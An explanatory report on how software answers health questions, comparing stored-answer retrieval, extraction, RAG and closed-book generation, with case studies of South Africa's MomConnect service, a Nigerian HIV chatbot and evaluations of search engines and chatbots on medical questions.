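# Retrieved or generated answers to health questions: accuracy, relevance and speed

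## Four ways for a computer to answer a health question

Health question answering is the use of software to answer questions about symptoms, medicines, tests and treatment. Its users include patients, parents, and nurses and doctors who need one line from a long guideline. Many newer systems rely on a large language model, a program that has learned to write new text from a vast amount of existing text.

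The systems follow four basic designs. In answer retrieval, the software finds an answer that people have already written and sends it unchanged. In extraction, a language model chooses passages from a source document, and the user sees them word for word. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software first fetches documents, and a language model then writes a new answer from them. In closed-book generation, the model writes from its training alone. The designs differ in speed. They also differ in whether a person or a language model writes the sentences a patient reads, and this largely determines what kind of mistake the patient is likely to encounter.

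### One question, four answers

Can a breastfeeding mother take ibuprofen? The NHS, the UK's public health service, says yes on its web page *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking or using ibuprofen*. Ibuprofen is one of the painkillers the NHS usually recommends to breastfeeding mothers, because very little reaches the milk and side effects in the baby are unlikely. The NHS advises a mother to speak to a midwife, health visitor, pharmacist or doctor if her baby is feeding less well than usual.

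A service that uses answer retrieval stores questions, each with an approved answer. Suppose one stored question is "Is ibuprofen safe while breastfeeding?" and the staff have attached the NHS passage to it. A mother types "can i take ibuprofen if im feeding my baby". The software compares her message with every stored question, picks the closest and sends the attached passage, which begins: "You can take ibuprofen or use it on your skin while breastfeeding." Every mother whose message is matched to that question gets the same text, whatever else she mentioned. If no stored question is close enough, the software can decline to answer or pass the message to a human, which is called deferral.

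Extraction starts from the whole page. In one version, which *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) describes, a program numbers the lines of a guideline and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model returns only line numbers, and ordinary code prints the matching lines. If the sentences of the NHS page are numbered without the headings, sentences 1 to 7 deal with pregnancy and 8 to 12 with breastfeeding. A model that returns "8, 12" gives the mother the permission and the advice about poor feeding. Because the model never types the sentences, it cannot change their wording. Asking a model to copy out the relevant sentences is simpler, but it could still change the wording. Google's featured snippets are similar to extraction, showing a passage that describes a web page above the link to it.

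In a RAG system, a search step fetches a few passages, and a program gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to use them. The reply might read: "Yes. Ibuprofen is one of the usual choices for breastfeeding mothers, since very little of it passes into the milk. Tell your midwife if your baby starts feeding poorly." Nobody at the NHS wrote those sentences, and nobody checked them before the mother read them. But generating the reply lets the system fit it to her circumstances. Suppose her baby was premature. The NHS passage on ibuprofen does not mention prematurity, but the NHS's *Breastfeeding and medicines* asks mothers to tell their GP about a premature birth or newborn jaundice, because either may affect which medicines they can take. A RAG system that fetched both pages could combine the two points in one reply, whereas a stored answer combines them only if its writer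 thought to do so.

Some systems put quotations inside a written answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, ask models to follow each clinical claim with a short word-for-word quote from the guideline, so that a clinician can check the claim on the spot. Simple code can confirm that the quote is genuine, but it is harder to check that the quote supports the whole claim. For example, the genuine quote "You can take ibuprofen" supports only half of the claim "You can take ibuprofen and need not watch for anything".

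Closed-book generation answers without searching. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, a 2020 paper, used the name "closed-book question answering" for a test in which a model receives only the question, so any knowledge it uses must come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a question as common as the ibuprofen one, the reply would probably look much like the RAG reply, but no one could identify the text behind it.

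### How software finds the right text

Answer retrieval and RAG both search a corpus, the collection of texts available to the system, and extraction needs a way to choose the right document first. Word search scores a text by the words it shares with the question. Under the classic scheme, TF-IDF, a word counts for more when it occurs often in a text and rarely in the rest of the corpus, so "ibuprofen" outweighs "take". BM25, a later refinement, adds less to the score each time a word is repeated and lowers the scores of long texts, which would otherwise score well just because they contain more words.

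Embedding search compares texts by meaning. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Feldman, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Healthier LLMs*, searched UK public health guidance using embeddings of 768 to 4,096 numbers each. Two embeddings are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the lengths of both lists. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. With lists of just two numbers, a question at (2, 1) and a passage at (4, 2) point in the same direction and score 1, while a passage at (1, 2) scores 0.8. Guidelines rarely use the same wording as the people who consult them, so Ive and colleagues also describe an index in which a language model writes a typical question for each section, and the software embeds that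 question together with the section's text.

Each method makes different mistakes. Suppose the mother writes "Can I take Nurofen while breastfeeding?", using a British brand name for ibuprofen. The NHS passage on plain ibuprofen doesn't contain the brand name, but the heading of the NHS's *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking ibuprofen and codeine* does, because Nurofen Plus is a brand of the combined tablet. Word search may therefore put the wrong page first. The combined tablet contains codeine, an opioid that breastfeeding mothers should avoid. Embedding search is more likely to link Nurofen to ibuprofen, but it can confuse two drugs that appear in similar sentences.

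Hybrid search runs both and merges the ranked lists. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, use a common rule called reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each text this score:

score = 1 / (60 + rank in the word list) + 1 / (60 + rank in the embedding list)

If the plain ibuprofen page ranks third by words and first by meaning, it scores 1/63 + 1/61, or about 0.0323. The codeine page, first by words and fourth by meaning, scores 1/61 + 1/64, or about 0.0320, and drops to second place. Adding 60 to each rank keeps a single first place from deciding the result, so a text does best by ranking well in both lists. Feldman and colleagues add a weight so that the embedding list can count for more than the word list.

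Two measures describe how well a search did. Precision@k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. Recall@k is the share of all relevant texts that appear among the first k. Suppose the corpus holds three texts that answer the ibuprofen question: the NHS passage on ibuprofen, the NHS page on breastfeeding and medicines, and nidirect's *Taking medication while breastfeeding*, from Northern Ireland's government website. A search returns these five results first:

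| Rank | Text | Answers the question? | Precision@k | Recall@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ibuprofen and breastfeeding (NHS) | Yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Ibuprofen and pregnancy (NHS) | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Medicines while breastfeeding (nidirect) | Yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Ibuprofen and fertility (NHS) | No | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | Ibuprofen with codeine in pregnancy (NHS) | No | 2/5 | 2/3 |

The third good text sits further down, so recall stays at two thirds until k is large enough to reach it. Many experiments label just one text per question as correct. Recall@k is then the share of questions for which that text appears among the first k results, and precision@1 is the share for which it comes first. Feldman and colleagues score their searches this way and acknowledge that several passages may answer a question equally well, though only one is counted. Someone must also decide what "relevant"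 means. All five texts in the table are about ibuprofen or breastfeeding, so topic alone can't separate the good ones from the rest. *mamabench and mamaretrieval* (2026), a pair of test sets for maternal and newborn health, grades a passage that answers the question above one that is only on topic.

The measure that matters depends on the system's design. A system that sends a single stored answer needs its first result to be good. A RAG system can still answer well when the first result is poor, if it also retrieves a good passage and the model uses that passage.

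### Relevant, accurate, faithful, complete

An answer is relevant if it addresses the question the person asked. For example, the extraction system might return sentence 1 of the NHS page, which advises against ibuprofen in pregnancy unless a doctor prescribes it. The sentence is true and copied word for word from the page that also contains the mother's answer. But she asked about breastfeeding, and after reading it she may well decide not to take the tablets.

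An answer is accurate if it is medically correct. Quoting official advice does not guarantee accuracy, because advice changes. *Codeine* (2007), in the UK medicines regulator's bulletin Drug Safety Update, advised that "most mothers should be able to use codeine-containing analgesics safely during breastfeeding". *Codeine* (2013), in the same bulletin, warned that breastfeeding mothers should not use the drug, which can pass into the milk and harm the baby. The NHS's Specialist Pharmacy Service still advises against it in *Using codeine, dihydrocodeine or tramadol during breastfeeding*. A system that quoted the 2007 article perfectly would therefore give dangerous advice. Both articles remain on the government's website with the publication date 11 December 2014, and their real dates appear elsewhere on the page, so software that sorted pages by publication date could not tell the old advice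 from the new.

Official sources can also differ at the same time. In Wales, Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board's *Breastfeeding and medicines* advises mothers to check with a pharmacist, GP or health visitor before taking ibuprofen, which is more cautious than the NHS page's advice. A grader using one text may mark down an answer that matches the other, which is one of several reasons accuracy scores are uncertain.

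Faithfulness is whether the source text supports everything in the answer. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, a RAG system that receives only the NHS page might write that the baby gets, on average, less than 0.38 per cent of the mother's dose, adjusted for body weight. LactMed, a US government database on medicines and breastfeeding, reports this figure from milk samples of 13 women, but the NHS page does not include it, so the answer is accurate but unfaithful. A model can also give good advice that contradicts its source, as it would if it received only the 2007 codeine article and warned the mother off codeine.

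Many papers call any unsupported claim a hallucination, but others use the word only for false statements. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, notes both uses and adopts the first. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates faithfulness to the source from factuality, which concerns the world. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) shows when the two tests give different results. For the ibuprofen question, a bare "yes" passes both, while "No" and "Yes, and none of it reaches your milk" fail both. The tests disagree only on a correct answer with a true addition missing from the source, such as the 0.38 per cent, which is factual but not faithful. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used. For a closed-book answer, faithfulness is undefined until a grader picks a text to compare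 it with.

An omission is something the person needed to know and the answer left out. "Yes, you can take ibuprofen while breastfeeding" is relevant, accurate and faithful, but it leaves out the advice about a baby who feeds poorly. For the mother of a premature baby, even the full NHS passage leaves something out, since the point about prematurity is on another page. Graders who compare an answer only with its source will miss this kind of omission. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician objected that Google's Gemini gave advice on conceiving with low fertility without mentioning ovulation strips or timed intercourse, which doctors recommend first.

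### Where each design tends to go wrong

Answer retrieval typically fails by returning a reviewed answer to the wrong question. A mother who asks about Nurofen may receive the answer about Nurofen Plus, read that she must not take it, and go without a painkiller she could have taken. The reverse mistake is worse, because a mother who asks about Nurofen Plus and receives the answer about plain ibuprofen may take codeine, which the NHS warns can cause breathing problems in her baby.

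Extraction more often cuts the right text short. The NHS warns about the combined tablet and, two short paragraphs later, says that ibuprofen on its own is fine. A system that shows only the warning would needlessly alarm a mother who takes plain ibuprofen. Google's snippets once made a worse mistake about seizures, presenting a list of things not to do as instructions, as Robertson reported in *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln*. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president in charge of search, said Google fixed this by extracting enough of the context.

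A RAG system can retrieve the right text and misread it. Given the NHS passages on plain ibuprofen and on ibuprofen with codeine, a model might write that ibuprofen can make a breastfed baby sleepy and short of breath, when those are effects of codeine. Such errors are hard for a patient to spot because the answer sounds sourced. Search Engine Journal's report on a Guardian investigation of Google's AI-written search summaries quotes a specialist at Pancreatic Cancer UK who called advice to avoid high-fat foods "completely incorrect" for patients with that cancer. Such advice could come from misreading a good page or from correctly reading a bad one, and the answer would look equally confident to the patient either way. RAG also has all the weaknesses of its search step, and the model can still add claims that aren't in the retrieved text.

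Closed-book generation typically fails by inventing facts. A model might tell the mother to wait four hours after each dose of ibuprofen before feeding, but neither the NHS nor LactMed gives such a rule. LactMed reports that when researchers repeatedly tested one woman's milk, they found the highest level about four hours after a dose.

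## MomConnect: approved answers for pregnant women in South Africa

MomConnect is a free messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers, which South Africa's National Department of Health launched in 2014. Health workers in public clinics invite women to join at their first antenatal visit. The service sends them health information by SMS or WhatsApp until the baby is two, according to the department's *What is MomConnect?* It has supported more than 5.2 million mothers, according to *MomConnect* by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

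Women can also write back with questions, which a helpdesk answers. After the service moved to WhatsApp, it received more than 1,000 questions a day, according to *The Power of Dialogue* by Reach Digital Health (formerly Praekelt.org), the nonprofit that runs MomConnect with the department. At peak times, a team of three received over 1,200 messages a day (Verma, *Using AI to improve maternal health chatbots in South Africa*, 2022). That is over 400 messages each, or about one every 72 seconds in an eight-hour shift. The median wait for a reply had already reached 20 hours by 2019, according to *Towards Automating Healthcare Question Answering in a Noisy Multilingual Low-Resource Setting* (Daniel, Brink and colleagues, 2019).

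Helpdesk operators retrieved answers by hand, searching a collection of standard replies and forwarding the one that fitted. If none did, a trained midwife wrote a personal reply. Mothers could browse the standard replies themselves, but the menus were long and most people sent their question to the helpdesk instead. A question about heartburn therefore waited in the same queue as a message like Verma's example, from a woman who could not feel her baby move.

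### Choosing among 126 answers

Daniel and colleagues tested whether software could take over the operator's search. In 2018 the department gave them access to about 230,000 anonymised past questions, each paired with the reply staff had sent. The messages were short and full of misspellings and shorthand, and some mixed languages. Of the 86,211 users, about 59 per cent had signed up in English and 20 per cent in Zulu, but only 97 people in Ndebele. The standard replies were all in English, so a woman who asked about morning sickness in Zulu got an English paragraph about dry biscuits and ginger.

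Staff had revised their replies over the years, so the data contained 42,675 different ones. The researchers merged near-duplicates using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words in the two. "Eat dry bread" and "eat dry toast" share two words out of four and score 0.5. The researchers kept only replies that staff had sent at least 128 times. This left 126 templates, which covered close to 70 per cent of the data, or about 150,000 questions. The researchers trained the models on 90,000 of these questions and held back 30,000 for the final test.

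The simplest model used only which words a message contained, and it picked the right template 54.15 per cent of the time. Another method turned each message into an embedding and chose an answer based on the answers to the most similar past questions. Its embeddings placed "child" close to "baby", "bbe" and "bby", which should help with text-message spelling, but it was right only 54.43 per cent of the time. The best model was a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a message word by word and carries information forward from earlier words. Its first choice was right 62.13 per cent of the time.

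The researchers considered this too weak for real use. They suggested showing a helpdesk operator the model's top five templates, which included the right one for 89.56 per cent of the test questions. This share fell to 81.23 per cent for the quarter of test questions with the least common words, a rough stand-in for questions in the smaller languages.

The "right" answer here is the template that staff actually sent, even if it was a poor reply or another template would have worked equally well. The scores therefore measure agreement with a busy helpdesk's choices, and no clinician judged the answers.

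The 89.56 per cent also leaves out questions that none of the 126 templates had answered. The table applies the study's figures to 1,000 questions like those in the test, then to 1,000 from everything mothers sent, assuming that 70 per cent of these had a template.

| Result for 1,000 questions | Questions with a template | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right template comes first | 621 | 435 |
| Right template comes second to fifth | 275 | 192 |
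| No right template among the five | 104 | 373 |

For 300 of the 373 failures in the last column, there was no right template for the model to find. A better search would not help these women until someone wrote the missing answers. Daniel and colleagues suggested that a semi-automated helpdesk could deal with about 70 per cent of queries, but the share is nearer 63 per cent after subtracting those where the model missed an existing template.

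### From templates to content cards

IDinsight, a research organisation that works with governments and charities, built Ask-A-Question, the system that MomConnect adopted. The first version for MomConnect, which Verma described while it was still in testing, compared a mother's message with the stored replies and sent her the closest matches. If none helped, she could forward her question to the helpdesk. The developers had to teach the software some local context, for example that "delivery" on this service means birth.

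On past messages from the service, the right reply was among the top five suggestions about 65 per cent of the time, above the 50 per cent minimum the operator had set for going ahead. The 2019 study's figure was higher, but its model was trained on 90,000 answered questions and tested only on questions with a known template. IDinsight's methods used staff-written tags, a handful of example questions or the text of the replies alone.

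A more important difference is who chooses among the five. The 2019 proposal left the choice to a helpdesk operator, who would recognise a wrong template and could look for another. Ask-A-Question leaves it to the mother, who knows her own situation better than the operator does but doesn't know the answer to her question.

IDinsight later rebuilt the software around embeddings from large language models. Staff divide their material into content cards, each a short text on one subject. The software uses cosine similarity to compare a message's embedding with those of the cards, and returns the five closest cards word for word. For MomConnect, the health department and Reach wrote cards for the most common questions, health professionals checked them, and the government approved them (Ravinutala, 2024, *Why "Ask A Question"?*).

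A separate part of the system looks for emergencies. NPR's *A robot answers questions about health*, a 2023 report, gives the example of a woman who was 39 weeks pregnant and noticed a slightly pink discharge. The system sent another fixed text, which began "It sounds like this might be serious" and told her to go to a health provider in an emergency or call one of the numbers listed. It could not tell her whether the discharge was normal so close to birth.

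### Why the builders refused to generate answers

Ravinutala, IDinsight's chief data scientist, argues that no cheap system can yet write answers for a whole population with a guarantee against errors. An invented answer about a pregnancy could kill someone and damage trust in a government service that millions of women use. Sending stored text removes the risk of invented answers. It also protects against users who craft messages to make a language model ignore its instructions, since no model writes the reply. When users complain about an answer, staff can rewrite the card it came from.

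Organisations can still choose generated answers. IDinsight's *Ask A Question* describes two routes in the software. One returns the closest cards, and the other passes them to a language model that writes a reply. Operators turn on the second by changing one setting, but Ravinutala says they must then accept some hallucinations.

IDinsight's experience with the second route supports the caution. *No more hallucinations* (2024) reports that models given clear instructions still made things up and sometimes answered from their training instead of the cards. The developers therefore added a step in which another model checks whether each reply agrees with the cards. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did this "remarkably well" on their test data, but gave no figures. Organisations that can't send data to OpenAI can run a smaller checking model, AlignScore, themselves. The check catches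 unsupported claims, but it would pass a faithful summary of the wrong card.

### Is an approved answer always accurate?

Ravinutala promises answers that are "a hundred percent accurate", with no hallucinations and nothing misleading. Sending stored text does guarantee that the software generates no new claims, but an answer can still be wrong or misleading if the software picks the wrong card or staff wrote a poor one.

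A template that doctors have approved can still answer the wrong question. Reach gives "pain in my belly" as a typical message. Daniel and colleagues print one template that explains heartburn and recommends small meals and the remedy Gaviscon, and another that lists the signs of labour and tells the woman to make sure she can get to a hospital. Both give sensible advice, but the heartburn template would mislead a woman in labour who settled on it.

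Cards can also leave things out. The template on morning sickness suggests dry bread, ginger and plenty of water, but it doesn't say when vomiting is bad enough to need a clinic.

Approved answers can also go out of date. Official advice on codeine and breastfeeding reversed within six years, and a card written before such a change would keep reaching mothers until somebody edited it. Ask-A-Question lets users report a card as outdated or confusing and shows these reports to managers on a dashboard. But a mother who has not heard that the advice changed has no reason to report the card as outdated, so the health department still has to review the cards itself. A single edit then corrects the answer for everyone.

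Staff wrote cards only for the most common questions. In the 2019 data, about 30 per cent of replies fell outside the common templates, and many of these were sent only once or twice. Unless the operator sets a minimum match score, a woman with an unusual question will receive the five closest approved answers, even if none of them addresses it. The dashboard also flags topics with missing content, which helps women who ask about them later.

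Even so, using approved answers has two advantages. Reviewers can read every card before any mother sees it, which they can't do with answers that a model has yet to write. A mother can also often see that a card is about something else and ask for the helpdesk, but she would have no such clue if a model invented a dose.

### What the service does now

Reach's conference abstract *AI-Powered Personalisation at Scale* (2026) says that Ask-A-Question uses large language models to give "real-time, tailored responses", which could mean that MomConnect has started to generate answers. Other descriptions suggest a more limited system. Reach Digital Health describes a chatbot that can ask a few questions to clarify a vague message, and scores the system on how well it matches questions to stored answers. The Agency Fund's *Reach Digital Health* describes plans to use generative AI to collect information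 from mothers in conversation and to adapt the messages they receive. ITU lists symptom checkers and a human-operated helpdesk with AI triage.

Most likely, a language model now helps to work out what a mother is asking, but the answer still comes from a card. Ravinutala's August 2024 account is the clearest statement that mothers receive stored text. No later description contradicts it outright, but changing a single setting would let the model write the answers.

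Reach Digital Health reports 83 per cent accuracy in matching questions to answers. It does not explain how it measured this, or whether a match counts when the right answer ranks fifth. If the figure holds for all messages, 170 of every 1,000 questions do not get the right answer. That would be a clear improvement on the 350 per 1,000 in 2022, if the two tests were similar.

The figure for urgent messages, 85 per cent, is harder to interpret. Reach counts about 100,000 urgent queries that needed a human by May 2025. It puts the total number of questions at 880,000 by 2025, while the abstract gives more than 600,000 by May of that year, so urgent messages would make up between 11 and 17 per cent of the total. If those shares are roughly right, software that never flagged anything would be correct for 83 to 89 per cent of messages. An accuracy of 85 per cent therefore doesn't show whether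 the software detects urgent messages well. Nor does it show the share of real emergencies that the software misses, which is what matters to a woman who is bleeding.

The effect on the helpdesk is clearer. Verma and You (2024), in *Breaking language barriers with IDinsight's generative AI tool*, report that the first version cut the helpdesk's workload by 60 per cent, though part of that cut may come from women who gave up after reading five cards that didn't help. User feedback doesn't show whether the answers helped. Reach Digital Health's *MomConnect* reports that 98.6 per cent of mothers recommend the service, but they are rating all of it, including the reminders and the helpdesk.

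### Matching questions about HIV in Nigeria

A smaller project used the same design for young Nigerians living with HIV. In *Domain-specific Embeddings for Question-Answering Systems*, Martin, Pande and colleagues (2024) chose stored answers because they considered language models too likely to give wrong answers. People with HIV worked with experts from Nigeria and Switzerland to write the questions and answers in English and Nigerian Pidgin. The chatbot uses embeddings to match each message to a stored question, which works better for short, informal messages than matching them to a paragraph of advice.

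Survey responses from people who had used the chatbot indicated that it mostly understood their questions and found a suitable answer. Users are in a good position to judge whether a reply addressed their question, but they are less able to notice when it was written for someone in a slightly different situation, such as a person on another treatment.

One of the researchers, Christoph Pimmer, now leads a trial of an HIV chatbot for newly diagnosed adults in Nigeria. The trial will test whether the chatbot improves their knowledge of HIV compared with a control group, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Pilot RCT and Interview Study on an HIV Chatbot in Nigeria*. Patients use it on WhatsApp, mostly by pressing buttons and sometimes by typing, according to Biotech Hunter's copy of the trial record. Buttons avoid the matching problem because each choice is unambiguous, but they also bring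 back the menus that mothers in South Africa had preferred to skip.

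## Search engines and chatbots tested on the same health questions

Women who write to MomConnect receive text that a health department has approved. Search engines and general chatbots offer no such guarantee, because a search engine draws on the whole web and a chatbot writes its own answer. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested both on the same 150 questions. The search engines answered 50 to 70 per cent correctly and the language models about 80 per cent. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, from September 2026, cites these figures as evidence that language models are substantially more accurate. But much of the gap comes from how the 2024 study scored web pages.

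### Turning a page of results into a yes or a no

The questions come from the Health Misinformation track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search software, with 50 questions for each year from 2020 to 2022. Each is a yes-or-no question, and the organisers supply the answer that current medical practice supports. One asks whether dexamethasone, a steroid, is a good treatment for croup (yes). The 2020 questions are all about COVID-19. *Explainable online health information truthfulness in Consumer Health Search* gives the example "Can ibuprofen worsen COVID-19?" (no).

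Fernández-Pichel and colleagues sent each question to Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and collected the top 20 pages. A program split the pages into passages, and a ranking model picked those most relevant to the question. The researchers then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer "yes", "no" or "no answer provided", telling it to use only those passages. They compared its answer with the official one, so any misreading by GPT-3 changed the search engines' scores. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-3 makes mistakes when reading the passages, and they had not yet had people check its answers.

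Bing did slightly better, but none of the differences between the four engines were statistically significant. Pages ranked near the bottom of the 20 were about as accurate as those at the top.

### Why the search engines scored lower

At any given position in the rankings, the page gave no clear yes or no for an average of 15 to 20 of the 50 questions in a set. The researchers counted these pages as failures. For example, if the first result is right for 30 questions, wrong for 5 and gives no answer for 15, the search engine scores 60 per cent. Without the 15 unanswered questions, it scores 30 out of 35, or 86 per cent, which is within the 80 to 90 per cent that the researchers report for pages that did answer.

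The researchers made the language models answer "yes" or "no", so the models could not leave a question open. Guessing would get about half the questions right if yes and no were equally common. Guessing on the 15 unanswered questions would raise the search engine's score in this example to about 75 per cent, close to the models' 80. The models were also wrong about 20 per cent of the time, while only 10 to 15 per cent of search results gave a wrong answer. A wrong "yes" could lead a patient to a useless or harmful treatment, which is worse than finding a page that doesn't answer the question.

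Real users skip pages that don't help, so the researchers simulated two kinds of user. The "lazy" user accepts the first answer found. The "diligent" user reads until three pages have given an answer, then accepts the majority answer. If the first four pages give no answer, "no", "yes" and "yes", the lazy user concludes "no" and the diligent user "yes". Lazy users looked at 1.4 to 2 results on average, and diligent users at 4.3 to 5.5. Both still did worse than the language models, so unhelpful pages do not explain the whole gap.

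More surprisingly, the diligent users made no fewer wrong decisions than the lazy ones. If each answering page had an independent 85 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three would be right 94 per cent of the time. The extra reading didn't help, probably because when one page is wrong, others on the same question tend to be wrong too. This explanation fits the few questions that every language model got wrong, for which only 4 to 23 per cent of the top ten search results were right, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for all questions.

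### What a yes or no leaves out

Forced answers are easy to score and leave no room for a grader's opinion. They show whether a system gets the central fact right, but they don't assess doses, warnings or omissions, and the scoring sometimes penalizes sensible advice.

When the researchers let the models explain their wrong answers, the most common and most serious error was contradicting medical consensus. GPT-4, for example, suggested that evening primrose oil may reduce eczema symptoms. Other errors are more debatable. Asked "Can bleach prevent COVID-19?", models answered no and said that people should not ingest it. The official answer is yes, because bleach disinfects surfaces. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues think a human would be unlikely to misread the question this way, but the "wrong" answer is the safe one for anyone thinking of drinking bleach. Another model said that an ankle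 brace does not heal a fracture by itself but gives support and eases pain. The researchers classed this answer as ambiguous but acknowledged that it could be useful.

### Wording, and help from search results

All seven models are old now, and five date from 2023 or earlier. Four came from OpenAI: text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 (both versions of GPT-3), GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT in June 2023), and GPT-4. The others were Google's Flan-T5, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and MedLlama3, a version of Llama tuned on medical material.

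Each model received the questions in three forms. One was the question alone, and another began "I am a non-expert user searching for medical advice online". The third told the model that a committee of leading scientists and doctors was reviewing the best research. The table shows the percentage of the 50 questions from 2022 that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Question alone | Non-expert user | Expert committee |
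|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 76 | 48 | 68 |
| text-davinci-003 | 76 | 72 | 72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 80 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 86 | 88 |
| Flan-T5 | 56 | 54 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 | 82 | 80 | 80 |
| MedLlama3 | 78 | 76 | 80 |

Each question is worth two percentage points, so small differences mean little. But text-davinci-002 answered 14 fewer questions correctly when the prompt described the user as a non-expert. The seven models averaged 76 per cent with the question alone, 71 per cent with the non-expert prompt and 79 per cent with the expert-committee prompt. Patients are unlikely to write the expert-committee prompt, although it had the highest average. It also did not always work well, since GPT-4 scored only 68 per cent with it on the 2021 questions.

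The researchers also gave five of the models passages from Google's top five results and told them to weigh this evidence against their own knowledge. They report gains of up to 30 per cent for smaller models. The most striking gain was for text-davinci-002, which rose from 36 per cent to over 70 on the 2021 questions. "Weaker" is more accurate than "smaller", because that model has 175 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as Llama 3.1. Without the passages, text-davinci-002 also did worse than guessing, so part of its gain came from overcoming a very bad prompt.

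Elsewhere the benefit was less clear. On the COVID-19 questions, four of the five models did worse with a passage than without one when they received no other context. Few of the differences in any set were statistically significant, and the researchers call the results inconclusive. Accuracy depended heavily on the passages Google supplied. Models rarely failed when given three correct passages, but three wrong ones could make them less accurate.

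Newer models do better on questions scored as right or wrong. *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, from October 2026, tested five chatbots on dental emergencies and collected 27,300 answers. Accuracy ranged from 91.5 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 94.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1, with ChatGPT-5.2 at 93.5 per cent. The study used different questions from the 2024 comparison and didn't test search engines, so it can't show whether the gap between chatbots and search engines has widened. No one seems to have repeated the 2024 comparison with current models. The closest is an October 2026 study of Google's generated summaries, discussed below.

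### Finding autism services in Alabama

Some health questions call for a list instead of a yes or no. A social worker might need an occupational therapist in Huntsville, Alabama, who treats young adults and accepts Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. A therapist who meets only two of these conditions would not help the client. In *Using AI to enhance healthcare resource management and allocation*, Ahmadi, Baudry and colleagues (2026) compared several chatbots on requests like this. Working with Alabama's Department of Mental Health, they built a database of 1,615 service entries and wrote 60 test queries, ten in each of six categories.

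Their conventional chatbot worked like an online directory. It looked for known service names in the query, used a hand-made list of synonyms and tolerated small spelling differences. It returned matching providers, preferring those within 50 kilometres. The RAG chatbot compared an embedding of the query with embeddings of the provider profiles, kept those with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and applied the same distance limit. GPT-3.5 wrote the reply and was told to use only the retrieved profiles. The researchers also tested a GPT-4 chatbot with access to the database and four general chatbots without access.

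The conventional chatbot fully met seven of ten simple requests, five of ten requests with several conditions, and four of ten with unusual phrasing. One user asked for a "language specialist" for early intervention, and the chatbot did not connect this with speech therapists who do that work. For rare services such as equine therapy, it succeeded in two of ten attempts.

Ahmadi and colleagues report much higher scores for the RAG chatbot. For precision and recall, they counted a result as correct only if it met every condition in the query.

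| Type of query | Conventional: precision / recall | GPT-4 with database: precision / recall | RAG: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 87.5 / 70.0 | 91.3 / 87.5 | 96.2 / 97.2 |
| Several conditions | 71.4 / 50.0 | 87.1 / 83.3 | 94.3 / 95.5 |
| Specific place | 75.0 / 60.0 | 84.6 / 79.2 | 92.7 / 93.1 |

The direction of these results is believable because embeddings should handle loose phrasing better, but the exact figures deserve little weight. The researchers left partial matches out of the conventional chatbot's precision. On simple requests it gave seven correct results, two partial and one wrong, which they calculated as 7 out of 8, although their own definition gives 7 out of 10. They ran no significance tests, gave no counts for the RAG chatbot, and described one set of their comparison scores as "qualitative assessments rather than precise, scientifically measured values".

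The general chatbots mostly lacked the local facts. On the Huntsville request, their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0 for Claude to 51.6 for Gemini, against 63.2 for the conventional chatbot. Claude scored 0 because it offered general suggestions, such as contacting Alabama Medicaid, instead of naming providers. Gemini gave five different answers when the researchers asked it the same question five times. In this task, a conventional chatbot with the right database was more useful than a general chatbot without it. But the database dates from February 2024, and any of these systems would send clients to closed clinics unless somebody kept its information current.

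### Questions designed to draw out bad advice

In April 2026, newspapers reported that chatbots get half of medical questions wrong. The source was an audit in BMJ Open by Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026), *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*. In February 2025 they gave each of five chatbots 50 prompts, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers, judging 30 per cent of the 250 "somewhat problematic" and 19.6 per cent "highly problematic", 49.6 per cent in total. A problematic answer was one that could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

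The researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation and wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards bad advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) quotes one of these prompts: "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" The question assumes that raw milk has benefits, and a good answer has to challenge this before discussing quantity. Only two of the 250 prompts were refused, both by Meta AI, one about anabolic steroids and the other about alternatives to chemotherapy.

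Open prompts, which typically asked for a list, drew worse answers than closed prompts, which had a narrow correct answer. Open prompts produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half the prompts were open, about 59 per cent of open answers were problematic, against 40 per cent of closed ones. The headline figure averages the two, so a different mix of prompts would have changed it.

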